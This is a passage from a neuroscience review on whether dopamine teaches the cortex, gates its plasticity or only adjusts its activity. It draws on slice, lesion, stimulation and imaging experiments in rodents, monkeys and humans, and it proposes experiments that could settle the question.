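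Dopamine had no effect in the visual cortex. In the prefrontal cortex, it strengthened the synapses that had fired first, just as noradrenaline did. This is some of the most direct support for the first view, because it shows that dopamine can change prefrontal synapses even when it arrives after the activity that marked them. We would not expect this if dopamine only adjusted neurons' firing while it was present.

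The result still doesn't show that dopamine teaches the cortex in a living animal. A prediction error has to weaken synapses as well as strengthen them, and in this experiment only serotonin weakened them. He and colleagues did not test whether a drop in dopamine would do the same. They also used a solution with 50 micromoles of dopamine per litre. Foo and colleagues measured spontaneous rises in the cortex of living mice that averaged around 11 nanomoles per litre, over 4,000 times lower. Dopamine is diluted between the pipette and the synapse, so the true difference was smaller, but nobody knows by how much. He and colleagues recognized the problem and also used light to make axons release their own chemicals, but they did this in the visual cortex, where noradrenaline, not dopamine, strengthened the synapses.

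They also measured how long the traces last with noradrenaline-like and serotonin-like signals. Strengthening was about half as large when the chemical arrived 5 seconds late, and absent at 10 seconds. The trace for weakening was gone within 5 seconds. If traces at prefrontal synapses last as long for dopamine, which is plausible but untested, a signal that builds up over several seconds would still arrive in time.

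A longer-lasting trace makes it harder to credit the right action. Gerstner and colleagues describe a baby who reaches for a bottle and succeeds on the third attempt. If the trace fades too quickly, no synapse is still marked when the milk arrives. If it fades too slowly, the two failed attempts get nearly as much credit as the successful one. They argue that a trace lasting 0.2 to 2 seconds is best for learning such movements, which fits the striatum well. With a trace that halves every 5 seconds, an attempt that failed 4 seconds before the milk came would get 57 per cent as much credit as one made just before it.

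Repetition could solve this problem, because over many meals the successful movement comes before milk more reliably than the failed ones do. The cortex could therefore still learn from reward with slow traces and slow dopamine, but this learning would be better suited to things that stay the same over many trials, such as which features of a task matter, than to working out which movement just earned a reward. Wang and colleagues propose roughly this role for it.

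### What the signal contains

Foo and colleagues measured dopamine in the somatosensory cortex of mice, which handles touch. They implanted cells that change colour when dopamine binds to them and watched the cells through a thinned patch of skull. Seven mice with no experience of the apparatus were placed on a running disk, where they received no rewards and had nothing to predict. Dopamine rose in impulses about once every 140 seconds. The impulses lasted from 1 to 100 seconds, with an average of 12 to 15, and had no clear connection with running speed.

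These impulses do not look like reward prediction errors, because no cue or reward came before them. If the cortex treated each one as an error, it would strengthen whatever happened to be active. The implanted sensor cells can follow changes within a quarter of a second, so they did not stretch short signals into long ones. But another sensor the team tried picked up fast changes better, so the implanted cells may have missed brief signals that do carry an error.

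The mice could learn to control the impulses. In the second part of the experiment, a mouse got a drop of sugar water whenever its cortical dopamine rose above a threshold. The threshold rose after each success and then slowly fell until the next one. The mouse got no light or sound cue about its progress. By the second day of training, the mice produced larger and more frequent impulses and had a higher background dopamine level. The increase disappeared when the rewards stopped and returned in the three mice that got the rewards back. Three other mice that received sugar water at random times showed no increase.

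The impulses also came earlier. Before training, when the spout was dry, they began on average 11 seconds after the mouse started licking. On the second day of training, they began 5 seconds before it started. This resembles the shift in Schultz's monkeys, whose dopamine neurons first fired in a burst at the juice and later at the light that predicted it, although the shift here spanned many seconds and involved no external cue.

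The experiment shows that reward can shape cortical dopamine, but it is much weaker evidence that this dopamine shapes the cortex. The mice may have learned to put themselves into a state, such as alert anticipation, that happens to raise dopamine, and they could have learned that in the striatum. Foo and colleagues offer two ideas, neither of which requires dopamine to change cortical synapses. They argue that the mice must have some internal sense of their dopamine, probably through receptors in the cortex, and they speculate that the spontaneous impulses act as false prediction errors that prompt an animal to look for food.

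Recordings from dopamine axons can track faster changes, and in the prefrontal cortex they show mixed signals. *Functional diversity of dopamine axons in prefrontal cortex during classical conditioning* imaged single axons in mice as they learned that one sound predicted a reward and another predicted something unpleasant. Some axons responded more to the reward, but a larger number responded more to the unpleasant event. As the mice learned to tell the sounds apart, the axons that responded more to the unpleasant event also came to respond more to the sound that predicted it. The axons that responded more to the reward developed no such bias toward the reward sound.

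A reward prediction error should fall when something unpleasant happens, so the overall signal does not match the one that the models of Hennig and colleagues and of Tsurumi and colleagues broadcast to the cortex. It doesn't look like plain arousal either, because the response to the cue depended on what the cue meant. It could be a prediction error about threats. Testing this would require leaving out an expected unpleasant event and checking whether the axons' activity drops below its resting level. Morita and Kumar's model, which has separate dopamine channels for different rewards, could perhaps accommodate a threat channel, but they built it for food and water. The recordings also measure only the axons' activity, and the amount of dopamine released can depend on other things.

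### Errors in cortical neurons

Many studies have found activity in the cortex that follows reward prediction errors. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scanned humans and macaques as they chose between two options whose payoffs switched from time to time. They used functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity. In both species, activity followed the prediction error in the striatum and several frontal areas, including the anterior cingulate. A computer program could predict from frontal and striatal activity on a single trial whether the individual would stay with the same option or switch, with 69 per cent accuracy in humans and 64 per cent in macaques.

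Dopamine may have brought the error to the cortex, but the signal could also have arisen in other ways. Cortical areas receive information about the reward through the senses, and they may hold a prediction of their own. A neuron that the reward excites and the prediction inhibits would then show an error without any dopamine. The striatum and the other basal ganglia could also send an error through the thalamus, using ordinary fast transmitters. Functional MRI cannot distinguish these possibilities.

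Sang and colleagues also found that the areas with error signals strongly express genes connected with dopamine synapses. This is limited evidence that dopamine teaches the cortex, because the same areas were also rich in genes for synapses that use glutamate and, in one species or the other, for those that use serotonin, acetylcholine or GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter. In addition, the genes that the two species shared were most active in a type of neuron characteristic of the striatum, one of the areas compared.

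Even a genuine error signal in the cortex does not necessarily drive learning. Around most of the switches, a program could identify the best option from activity in these areas of the macaques' brains more reliably than the monkeys chose it, so the monkeys were not fully using the information available there.

An experimenter could test whether dopamine delivers error signals to a cortical area by recording those signals while silencing only the dopamine axons that end there. If the signals persisted, dopamine could not be delivering them. If they vanished, dopamine might have delivered them, or the neurons might need some background dopamine to respond normally. Restoring a steady level of dopamine would separate these possibilities, because a steady level can support normal firing but cannot carry an error that changes from trial to trial.

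## Whether learning fails when the cortex loses its dopamine

To find out whether the cortex needs dopamine to learn, experimenters have to remove the dopamine or add more. They have done this most thoroughly in the motor cortex of rats and mice.

### Learning to reach

Molina-Luna, Pekanovic and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine in Motor Cortex Is Necessary for Skill Learning and Synaptic Plasticity*, trained rats to reach through a narrow window and retrieve a food pellet without dropping it. After the first session, the experimenters injected 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine axons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimb. A second drug protected the noradrenaline axons. Over six days of training, with 100 attempts a day, the six rats that had lost dopamine axons learned much less than 11 rats given a harmless injection. Six other rats, in which the toxin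 damaged noradrenaline axons instead, did slightly worse than the controls, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The toxin had no effect on ten rats that had already learned to reach. If the motor cortex needed dopamine simply to fire normally, the toxin should have impaired practised reaches too. This is a useful test because practised reaches still depend on the motor cortex. In 2015, Jian-Zhong Guo and colleagues reported that switching off a mouse's motor cortex during a practised reach stops the movement.

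To try to reverse the damage, Molina-Luna and colleagues repeated the first six days of training with new rats, then implanted pumps that supplied the motor cortex with levodopa, which neurons convert into dopamine. Seven lesioned rats given levodopa caught up with the controls in three to four days, while seven given salt water did not improve. However, the difference between these two groups was not statistically significant when they were compared directly while the pumps were running, which makes the recovery less certain. Six days after the pumps were removed, the levodopa rats could still reach.

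The same laboratory got a clearer result two years later by destroying dopamine neurons in the VTA. The 16 lesioned rats barely improved in eight days. Seven of them then received levodopa in the motor cortex and were able to learn. They did significantly better than the nine that received salt water, though not as well as the controls. The lesion alone could not show where the rats needed dopamine, because the VTA also supplies the prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, but the recovery with levodopa suggests they needed it in the motor cortex.

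The VTA lesion reduced the dopamine-making enzyme in the motor cortex by about 70 per cent, and the direct injection reduced it by about a third. This may be why the VTA lesion stopped learning and the injection only slowed it.

Ghanayim, Benisty and colleagues (2025) silenced the dopamine input to the motor cortex in mice without destroying it (*VTA projections to M1 are essential for reorganization of layer 2-3 network*). According to Technion UK (2025), a charity that supports the university where the team works, learning stopped completely and resumed as soon as dopamine release returned. Skills the mice already had were unaffected.

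Ghanayim and colleagues also imaged neurons in the upper layers of the motor cortex. As normal mice learned, the average activity stayed the same, but its timing changed and so did which neurons were active together. Neurons that had responded to a tone gradually came to signal whether the reach had succeeded. None of these changes happened while the dopamine input was silent. Dopamine might bring information about success to these neurons, but such signals may instead develop only as a result of learning, in which case anything that stopped a mouse from learning would prevent them.

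### Why steady levodopa matters

The recovery with levodopa arguably fits a permissive role for dopamine better than the common interpretation that dopamine delivers reward signals to the motor cortex. The pumps ran continuously, so the drug's delivery did not depend on whether a reach was good or bad.

Suppose an accurate reach and a miss each leave a trace of 0.5 on the synapses that produced them, and the learning rate is 0.1. If dopamine signals an error of +1 after the accurate reach and −1 after the miss, the three-factor rule strengthens the first set of synapses by 0.05 and weakens the second by 0.05. If dopamine is constant and acts like an error of +1, the rule strengthens both sets by 0.05 and the rat's aim does not improve. Since the rats with pumps did improve, something other than the pump must have distinguished accurate reaches from misses.

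Dopamine may only have had to be present, while another signal determined which synapses changed. Alternatively, the surviving dopamine axons may have taken up the levodopa, turned it into dopamine and released it in bursts after successful reaches. Experimenters could distinguish these explanations by replacing levodopa with a drug that activates dopamine receptors directly, because axons can't turn such a drug into bursts of dopamine. If the rats still learned, the motor cortex would not need a dopamine signal that varies from one reach to the next.

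The timing of the failure also suggests that dopamine plays a permissive role. Rats with VTA lesions improved about as much as controls within the first session, but their gains did not build up from day to day. *Refinement of learned skilled movement representation in motor cortex deep output layer* (2017) reports that animals that lost dopamine only in the motor cortex also improved during a day's training, but lost much of the gain overnight and had to relearn it. If dopamine supplied the error for each attempt, improvement within a session should have suffered too. However, the gains within a session may come from the dorsal striatum, which gets most of its dopamine from the SNc and would have kept it after either lesion.

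Recordings from the motor cortex do not show a clear prediction error either. Gorkowska-Nosal, Drwiega and colleagues (2026), in *The role of dopamine-sensitive motor cortical circuits in the development and execution*, trained 27 mice to move a joystick for water that came a second later. Dopamine in the motor cortex rose with the movement, rose more when the movement was more vigorous, and was still high when the water arrived. When the experimenters delayed the water by two more seconds, dopamine fell at the usual time and rose again when the water came. When they withheld the water, dopamine slowly returned to its starting level, whereas a reward prediction error should have dropped below it. The sensor binds dopamine tightly, though, so it may have missed a brief dip.

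*Motor skill learning and reward consumption differentially affect VTA activation* (2018) examined the VTA dopamine neurons that project to the motor cortex, using a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. These neurons were active while rats were learning to reach for pellets, but not after their performance levelled off or when they were simply given food. Rats still miss some pellets after their performance levels off, so prediction errors should have continued. The protein builds up too slowly to reveal brief bursts, but the pattern suggests that this pathway is most active when there is a skill to learn.

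### Strengthening synapses in slices

Skill learning strengthens connections within the motor cortex. Rapid electrical stimulation can imitate this in slices of brain tissue by causing a lasting increase in synaptic strength, called long-term potentiation. Molina-Luna and colleagues repeated the stimulation until the response stopped growing. It reached 143 per cent of its original size in normal slices, but only 112 per cent with a D1 dopamine receptor blocker and 111 per cent with a D2 blocker. Neither drug changed the response to single pulses, so the blockers reduced the synapses' capacity to strengthen without weakening ordinary transmission.

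They found the same thing in living rats. Injecting either type of blocker into the motor cortex on the second and third days of training slowed learning, and the rats caught up within three days of the last dose. Injecting a D2 blocker into the dorsal striatum or the prefrontal cortex did not slow learning. This helps rule out leakage from the motor cortex as the cause of the slowing, but it doesn't show that the striatum is unnecessary, since the small injection reached only part of it.

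D1 and D2 blockers surprisingly had the same effect, even though the two receptor types usually push cyclic AMP in opposite directions. In *Dopamine Promotes Motor Cortex Plasticity and Motor Skill Learning via PLC Activation*, Rioult-Pedotti, Pekanovic and colleagues (2015) trace the shared effect to the enzyme phospholipase C instead. The receptors might also work together by acting in different cells. In *Dopamine Receptor-Expressing Neurons Are Differently Distributed throughout Layers of the Motor Cortex*, Cieslak, Drabik and colleagues (2024) found that neurons with D1 receptors and those with D2 receptors form separate populations in the mouse motor cortex.

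The prefrontal cortex follows somewhat different rules. *Dopamine Modulation of Motor and Sensory Cortical Plasticity among Vertebrates* describes one experiment there in which long-term potentiation needed D1 receptors but not D2 receptors. In another experiment, which used a method that depends on the exact timing of spikes, potentiation needed both. According to *The role of prefrontal catecholamines in attention and working memory*, D2 receptors on inhibitory neurons allowed the potentiation in that second experiment, and D1 receptors on the receiving neuron set the longest gap between two spikes that could still cause it.

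These results make it hard to argue that dopamine only adjusts activity in the cortex, but they do not show that it carries an error signal. A slice receives no rewards, and its dopamine axons no longer connect to the midbrain. Any dopamine in the slice therefore could not have signaled whether something had gone better than expected, yet the synapses strengthened normally. The presence of some dopamine seems to be enough for this kind of plasticity.

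### Learning associations in the prefrontal cortex

Victoria Puig and Earl Miller tested monkeys on a task that required both learning and a brief period of memory. *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex* describes the procedure:

1. The monkey saw a picture, which then disappeared.
2. After a short delay, two dots appeared, and the monkey got juice for looking at the one that went with the picture.
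3. Four trials in five used a pair of new pictures. The rest used pictures the monkey knew well.
4. Once the monkey was choosing correctly on 80 per cent of the new trials, with at least 30 correct trials for each new picture, another new pair replaced them.
5. After several such blocks, the experimenters injected a dopamine blocker or salt water into the left lateral prefrontal cortex.

The monkeys received the D1 blocker in 30 sessions and salt water in 20. The D1 blocker made them worse at learning the new associations but did not affect their performance with familiar pictures. Individual neurons also became less selective for the direction of the coming eye movement, but only on trials with new pictures. In separate sessions, a D2 blocker also impaired new learning and spared familiar associations.

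The familiar pictures were a good control because those trials had the same delay, eye movement and juice, so the drug can't simply have made the monkeys inattentive, clumsy or uninterested. By contrast, in *Dopaminergic modulation of appetitive trace conditioning*, Pezze, Marshall and Cassaday (2015) gave rats a D1 blocker that acted throughout the body, and found that it impaired movement or motivation even in rats that had already learned the task. Even so, the monkeys' new associations may have depended on activity that dopamine has to stabilize, while the familiar ones may have moved to connections that work without it. Blocking a receptor also removes the effects of both background dopamine and brief bursts, so it can't show whether dopamine teaches the cortex or only permits it to learn.

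Other kinds of reward learning survive the loss of prefrontal dopamine. *Subcortical Dopamine and Cognition in Schizophrenia* describes rats with dopamine lesions in the prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex. The rats could still learn that an action brought food, and they changed their behaviour when the food lost its value. But they failed to adjust when the action no longer affected whether food came. If dopamine in this area is a teaching signal, it seems to convey something more specific than which actions are rewarding.

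A change in learning after a prefrontal dopamine lesion could also begin in the striatum. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals* notes that changing dopamine in the prefrontal cortex also changes it in the striatum. *Computational psychopharmacology* describes marmosets in which experimenters depleted dopamine in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes. Brain scans then showed fewer available D2 receptors in the striatum, which suggests that dopamine activity there had increased. The motor cortex experiments are less open to this objection because local levodopa restored learning.

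### Adding dopamine to sensory cortex

Shaowen Bao, Vincent Chan and Michael Merzenich (2001) instead stimulated the VTA electrically while repeatedly playing rats a tone. Afterwards, a larger part of the primary auditory cortex responded to that tone, and the areas for neighbouring frequencies had shrunk. Sharp responses to the tone also appeared in a second auditory area that normally responds poorly to such tones.

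Two years later, Bao and colleagues played the sound after the stimulation instead of before it, and the sound's representation shrank. A permissive signal could produce this result if it allows synapses active before it to strengthen and those active after it to weaken. A teaching signal could also produce it. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to keep the order the same while changing the signal from a burst to a pause.

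Arsenault and Vanduffel (2019), in *Ventral midbrain stimulation induces perceptual learning and cortical plasticity in primates*, did a similar experiment in two monkeys and took more care to control attention. They first recorded from the electrodes in one monkey's VTA. Activity rose for pictures that usually predicted juice and fell for pictures that rarely or never did, as expected of neurons that signal reward prediction errors. In the main experiment, the monkeys judged the colour of a tiny square while faint stripes in one of two orientations appeared elsewhere on the screen, on the left or the right. For one of the four combinations of orientation and side, the experimenters stimulated the VTA for 0.2 seconds, starting 0.3 seconds after the stripes appeared.

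After many pairings, functional MRI showed a stronger response to the paired orientation, but only on the paired side. The effect was clearest in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognize objects. A computer program could now use activity there to distinguish the two orientations, which it could not do before. The monkeys did equally well on the colour task whichever pattern appeared, so they were probably not paying extra attention to the paired one.

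A second experiment tested whether such changes improve perception. During the pairing, the monkeys saw moving dots, only 2 per cent of which moved in a consistent direction. Afterwards, their ability to judge direction on the paired side had improved relative to the other side in all six rounds. Their tendency to favour one answer had also changed, but the measure of their ability accounts for that.

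Both teams show that VTA activity can change sensory cortex without practice at telling the stimuli apart, but it is less clear that dopamine caused the change. An electric current excites every kind of neuron near the electrode, including those that release glutamate or GABA. The VTA can also affect other brain regions that send noradrenaline or acetylcholine to the cortex. This matters especially for vision, because He and colleagues found that noradrenaline strengthened synapses in slices of mouse visual cortex and dopamine had no effect.

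The strength and rhythm of the stimulation are also a concern. Arsenault and Vanduffel used 100 pulses a second, several times the rate at which dopamine neurons usually fire in a burst. Murris, Arsenault and Vanduffel (2020), in *Frequency- and State-Dependent Network Effects of Electrical Stimulation Targeting the Ventral Tegmental*, point out that different frequencies can have different, even opposite, effects on behaviour.

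### Stimulating only the prefrontal axons

Ian Ellwood and colleagues (2017) avoided much of this uncertainty by using light to activate only the dopamine axons in the prefrontal cortex of mice. These axons were naturally active after a reward, but mice did not come to prefer a place where they had received the stimulation. When the experimenters replaced food with brief bursts of stimulation, the mice did not learn new links between cues and choices or maintain the ones they had already learned.

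The stimulation still changed their behaviour. Steady stimulation made the mice keep following a learned rule that was no longer correct, while bursts made them depart from it. This resembles the proposal that prefrontal dopamine controls whether an animal keeps its current plan or tries something else.

The failure to replace food is a serious problem for the view that prefrontal dopamine works as a reward signal for actions. Like the place-preference result of Vander Weele and colleagues, it is weaker evidence against the models of Tsurumi and colleagues, which use cortical dopamine only to train representations.

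Dopamine axons can also release glutamate, which makes any stimulation experiment harder to interpret. In 2005, Antonieta Lavin and colleagues reported that stimulating the VTA of rats caused a fast glutamate response in prefrontal neurons. They suggested that glutamate carries precisely timed signals about reward, while dopamine has a slower, modulating effect. If they are right, stimulating the axons could cause learning in the cortex even if dopamine does not, and killing the axons would remove both signals. The motor cortex results hold up fairly well against this objection because dopamine blockers impaired learning there and levodopa restored it. Neither treatment replaces or removes the glutamate.

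### Mice with dopamine in only part of the striatum

If cortical dopamine were necessary for learning in general, an animal with dopamine only in its striatum should learn very little. Richard Palmiter's laboratory made this test possible by breeding mice whose dopamine neurons cannot make dopamine. The mice hardly move or eat unless they receive levodopa. A virus injected into one part of the brain can travel back along the axons that end there to the neurons they come from and repair the gene those neurons need to make dopamine.

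Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, used this method to restore dopamine to the dorsal striatum. The treated mice could again learn which of two levers brought food. Darvas and Palmiter (2009), in *Restriction of dopamine signaling to the dorsolateral striatum is sufficient for many*, restored it to only the outer part of the dorsal striatum. The untreated dopamine-deficient mice they used for comparison failed every test.

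| Test | Dopamine only in the dorsolateral striatum |
|---|---|
| Telling cues apart | Normal |
| Recognizing objects | Normal |
| Learning and remembering locations | Normal |
| Learning to work for food | Slower than normal, but successful |
| Working harder and harder for each reward | Gave up sooner |

The treated mice learned each of these tasks at least partly. But in a later experiment, dopamine-deficient mice needed dopamine in both the amygdala and the whole striatum to learn to avoid a shock by moving to another compartment, so dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum alone would not have been enough. They did not need it restored to the cortex. After long training with dopamine available everywhere, dopamine in the striatum was enough to maintain the habit.

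This is the best evidence that animals can learn a good deal without the normal dopamine supply to the cortex, but it does not quite show that they can learn with none. The mice keep a working version of the gene in their noradrenaline neurons, which can release small amounts of dopamine in the cortex. The virus also repairs the whole neuron, so any branch that reaches the cortex will release dopamine there too. Macedo-Lima and Remage-Healey report that most VTA neurons that supply the motor cortex have no branches elsewhere, so this second problem is less of a concern for the motor cortex.

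Mice can also fail a test even when they are able to learn. In 2005, Palmiter's laboratory gave dopamine-deficient mice caffeine to get them moving and trained them to find food in a T-shaped maze. The mice learned where the food was, despite having almost no dopamine anywhere in the brain. So the untreated mice in Darvas and Palmiter's experiment may have failed partly because they could not or would not perform the task.

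The mouse results do not contradict the reaching experiments, because none of the tests in the table required a precise new movement. An animal could learn where food is without cortical dopamine and still need it to learn how to grasp a pellet. Testing the same mice on the reaching task would be a fairly simple way to find out whether dopamine in the striatum is also enough for learning to grasp.

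Dopamine is important for motor skills. In *Subtype-specific roles of nigrostriatal dopaminergic neurons in motor and associative learning* (2025), silencing one type of dopamine neuron that projects from the SNc to the striatum severely impaired mice as they learned to stay on a rotating rod. In another study, stimulating or inhibiting midbrain dopamine neurons as rats reached for food changed their movements gradually over repeated trials, as one would expect if the changes were learned. Motor learning probably needs dopamine in both the striatum and the motor cortex.

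### Reward learning stored in the cortex

Reward can change cortical synapses even if dopamine is not the teaching signal. Hattori and colleagues trained mice to choose between two options whose chances of reward switched from time to time. Over many sessions, the mice got better at using recent outcomes to guide the next choice. When the experimenters blocked an enzyme needed for synaptic plasticity in the orbitofrontal cortex during training, the mice failed to improve in this way. Blocking it in expert mice did not stop them from adjusting to outcomes within a session.

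This fits the proposal by Wang and colleagues that slow changes in synapses produce a faster kind of learning that works through activity. The result is good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex stores something learned from reward. But the enzyme responds to calcium and takes part in many kinds of plasticity, including some that do not need dopamine, so self-supervised prediction of rewards could depend on it too.

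Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, rewarded mice for changing the activity of a single chosen neuron in the motor cortex. The mice learned quickly, and the chosen neuron's activity increased more than that of its neighbours. The researchers stimulated individual neurons with light before and after learning, and found that connections in the motor cortex had changed within minutes, especially those involving neurons that were active before a trial began. They have not shown what caused these changes, but their method could be used to test whether dopamine did.

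### An experiment that could decide

A suitable experiment would start with two neurons in a mouse's motor cortex, A and B. Activity in A earns water and activity in B earns nothing. Throughout training, the experimenters would control dopamine release in the motor cortex and leave the striatum's supply alone. The next day, with natural dopamine release restored, they would measure the connections onto both neurons. The three possible roles of dopamine predict different results:

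| Dopamine in the motor cortex during training | If it teaches | If it is permissive | If it only adjusts activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Inputs to A strengthen | Inputs to A strengthen | Inputs to A strengthen |
| Steady, at the normal average level | Little useful change | Inputs to A strengthen | Inputs to A strengthen |
| Burst after B, pause after A | Inputs to B strengthen, inputs to A weaken | Inputs to A still strengthen | Inputs to A still strengthen |
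| None | Little useful change | Little change | Inputs to A strengthen if activity stays normal |

The third row is the most informative because it pairs water with A and dopamine with B. If the inputs to B strengthened, the direction of learning would have followed the dopamine rather than the water. The last row distinguishes a permissive role for dopamine from one in which it only adjusts activity, as long as the experimenters keep A and B as active as they would normally be.

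The size of the bursts would also matter. Coddington and colleagues matched their VTA stimulation to the natural dopamine response and triggered it according to what the mouse was doing. The same approach would work here, but the experimenters would have to measure dopamine in the motor cortex itself and space the trials widely, since dopamine may linger there for seconds. They should also use mice whose dopamine neurons lack the protein that packages glutamate for release. Otherwise, glutamate from the same axons could cause a change in the inputs to B.

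## How much the cortex learns without reward

An experimenter can remove the reward instead of the dopamine and see how much the cortex still changes. If most cortical learning is self-supervised, an animal that looks at something without a reward should end up with nearly the same visual cortex as one that looks at it to earn water.

### Mice in unrewarded corridors

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, made this comparison in mice running on a ball through two virtual corridors. The wall patterns came from photographs, such as leaves for one corridor and circles for the other. A sound played at a random point in each corridor, and in one corridor thirsty mice could then lick for water. After about two weeks, these mice licked in anticipation in that corridor and much less in the other. A second group ran through the same corridors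 for a similar time but was not thirsty and got no water. A third group saw only striped walls, to test whether running in virtual reality alone would change the cortex.

Zhong and colleagues recorded between 20,000 and 90,000 neurons at a time, and calculated for each one

selectivity = (average response to leaves − average response to circles) ÷ average of the two standard deviations

They counted a neuron as selective if the result was 0.3 or higher, or −0.3 or lower. For example, a neuron with an average response of 5 in one corridor and 4 in the other, and a standard deviation of 2 in both, scores 0.5 and would count as selective.

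After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the midline of the brain. The increase was similar in the mice that had received no water, but did not occur in the mice that had seen stripes. In the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, the proportion of selective neurons hardly changed in either group.

The mice then saw a different part of the leaf photograph, which never led to water. The thirsty mice licked there at first but stopped after more training, and their neural responses to the two leaf patterns became more distinct. The same neural change happened in the unrewarded mice, even though the difference had no consequences for them.

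One signal appeared only with reward. In the anterior visual areas, a group of neurons became more active as a thirsty mouse ran through the rewarded corridor, and their activity dropped when the water came. The rise began several seconds before the first lick. In the new leaf corridor, these neurons were more active on trials when the mouse licked than when it did not, so their activity seems to reflect whether the mouse expects water.

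Zhong and colleagues also tested whether unrewarded experience is useful later. Eleven new mice spent ten days running through photographic corridors without reward, seven ran through striped ones, and five had no experience of the corridors. All the mice then trained for five days with water as the reward. On the first day that they had to lick to get the water, only the mice that had already run through the photographic corridors learned to tell the corridors apart. By the fifth day, all three groups did well, so the earlier exposure made learning faster without clearly changing how well the mice finally performed.

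This is strong evidence that visual cortex can learn a lot without an external reward. But Zhong and colleagues did not manipulate dopamine, so their results don't show that the cortex learned without it. Foo and colleagues saw cortical dopamine rise spontaneously in mice that had no rewards to expect.

### Objects that change during an eye movement

A neuron in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex tends to respond most strongly to the same object wherever it appears in view. Neurons might learn this from timing, because two images that reach the eye within a fraction of a second of each other usually come from the same object. In 2008, Nuo Li and James DiCarlo tested this idea by breaking the usual pattern. An object appeared slightly above or below the point where the monkey was looking, and the monkey moved its eyes to it. At one of the two positions, the experimenters swapped the object for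 another during the eye movement, when monkeys are effectively blind.

Each of the 101 neurons recorded initially responded more to one object than to the other. At the swap position, this preference shrank by about 5 spikes a second for every 400 swaps, or roughly an hour of viewing. At the other position, it did not change on average.

The monkeys were free to look around, but they received rewards for looking at the objects. In *Neuronal Learning of Invariant Object Representation in the Ventral Visual Stream*, Li and DiCarlo (2012) therefore varied the size and timing of the reward. The neurons changed at the same rate in every condition, even when the monkeys' task did not involve the objects.

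The review *Mechanisms of object recognition* argues that Li and DiCarlo's result does not show that reward is unnecessary, and cites work by Yamashita and colleagues in which exposure alone was not enough for a similar kind of learning. The objection is fair, because some reward might still be needed to keep the animal alert and learning. But the result does count against a rule in which reward determines how much each synapse changes.

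*Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* (2026) gives some support to task-driven learning. Monkeys trained to discriminate objects had more selective inferotemporal neurons than untrained monkeys, and artificial networks that adjusted their connections to improve at the task predicted the differences well. But the trained and untrained monkeys differed in visual experience as well as reward, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Changes in mouse visual cortex also looked like the result of task training until Zhong and colleagues added an unrewarded group.

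### Learning without reward or learning by prediction

An animal can learn without reward and without predicting anything. In Li and DiCarlo's experiment, a Hebbian rule with a short memory could produce the same change. Suppose a neuron prefers a cup to a shoe. A cup appears at the swap position, and a shoe replaces it as the monkey moves its eyes there. The synapses that carried the cup's image are still marked when the neuron responds weakly to the shoe, so they weaken. When a cup replaces a shoe, the synapses that carried the shoe's image strengthen. The neuron's preference at that position fades without any prediction error. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* simulates the same experiment with a rule that uses both kinds of learning, which shows how hard it is to distinguish them by the outcome alone.

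Zhong and colleagues also leave open which learning rule the cortex uses. Models of the visual cortex don't settle the question either. According to *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, the artificial network that best matches mouse visual cortex learned by a contrastive method, which trains a network to respond similarly to altered versions of one image and differently to other images. This is self-supervised, because the images provide their own training signal, but the network doesn't have to predict its next input. Also, a network can resemble the cortex after training even if the two learned in different ways.

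### Responses to a world that stops moving

Better evidence for prediction comes from Georg Keller's laboratory. A mouse runs through a virtual corridor whose walls normally move past at the mouse's own speed. At random moments, the walls stop for a second while the mouse keeps running, and some neurons in V1 respond strongly to the mismatch between its running and what it sees. In Keller's account, signals related to movement excite these neurons and visual motion inhibits them, so the two cancel out when the walls move as expected.

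*NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* (Widmer, O'Toole and Keller, 2022) tested whether V1 has to learn this balance. The researchers raised mice in darkness and, before the mice had seen anything, removed NMDA receptors, which many kinds of synaptic plasticity require, from V1 in one hemisphere. The mice then spent six two-hour sessions in the virtual corridor. Afterwards, mismatch responses were weaker on the treated side, about as weak as in mice that had never experienced the normal link between running and seeing. Removing the receptors from adults that had grown up in the light did not weaken the responses. The mismatch response therefore seems to depend on plasticity within V1 during early visual experience.

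It is less certain whether the mismatch response is a prediction error. In *Feature selectivity can explain mismatch signals in mouse visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2021) showed mice stripes that moved at speeds unrelated to the mice's running. V1 neurons still responded strongly when the stripes stopped, and more strongly if the mouse was running. Many of these neurons also preferred slow movement. A neuron that responds to slow or still images, and responds more during running, could appear to detect an error. After other researchers disputed this explanation, Muzzu and Saleem (2023), in *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, objected to the usual comparison, in which the mouse runs during the mismatch and stands still during the replay.

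A recent human experiment has a similar weakness but includes a useful check. In *Visuomotor mismatch EEG responses over occipital cortex of freely moving human subjects* (Solyga, Zelechowski and Keller, 2026), people walked through a virtual corridor wearing a headset and scalp electrodes. When the view froze for half a second, one participant reported, "The world suddenly flew forward!" The electrical response to the freeze was much larger than when seated participants watched a replay. If walking itself had amplified this response, it should also have amplified the response to the sudden jump when the view caught up, but that response was about the same size in both conditions.

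Even a true error signal has to change synapses before it counts as learning. Jordan and Keller (2023), in *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex*, studied a signal that might help it do so. The locus coeruleus is a small brainstem nucleus that supplies the cortex with noradrenaline. The activity of its axons followed

error size = |running speed − speed of the walls|

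The vertical lines mean the sign is ignored, so a mouse running at 20 past still walls and a mouse standing still while the walls move at 20 both have an error of 20. While the mouse was running, the axons also responded more to a mismatch than to the same halt in a replay, the kind of comparison Muzzu and Saleem called for. The signal was similar in visual and motor areas.

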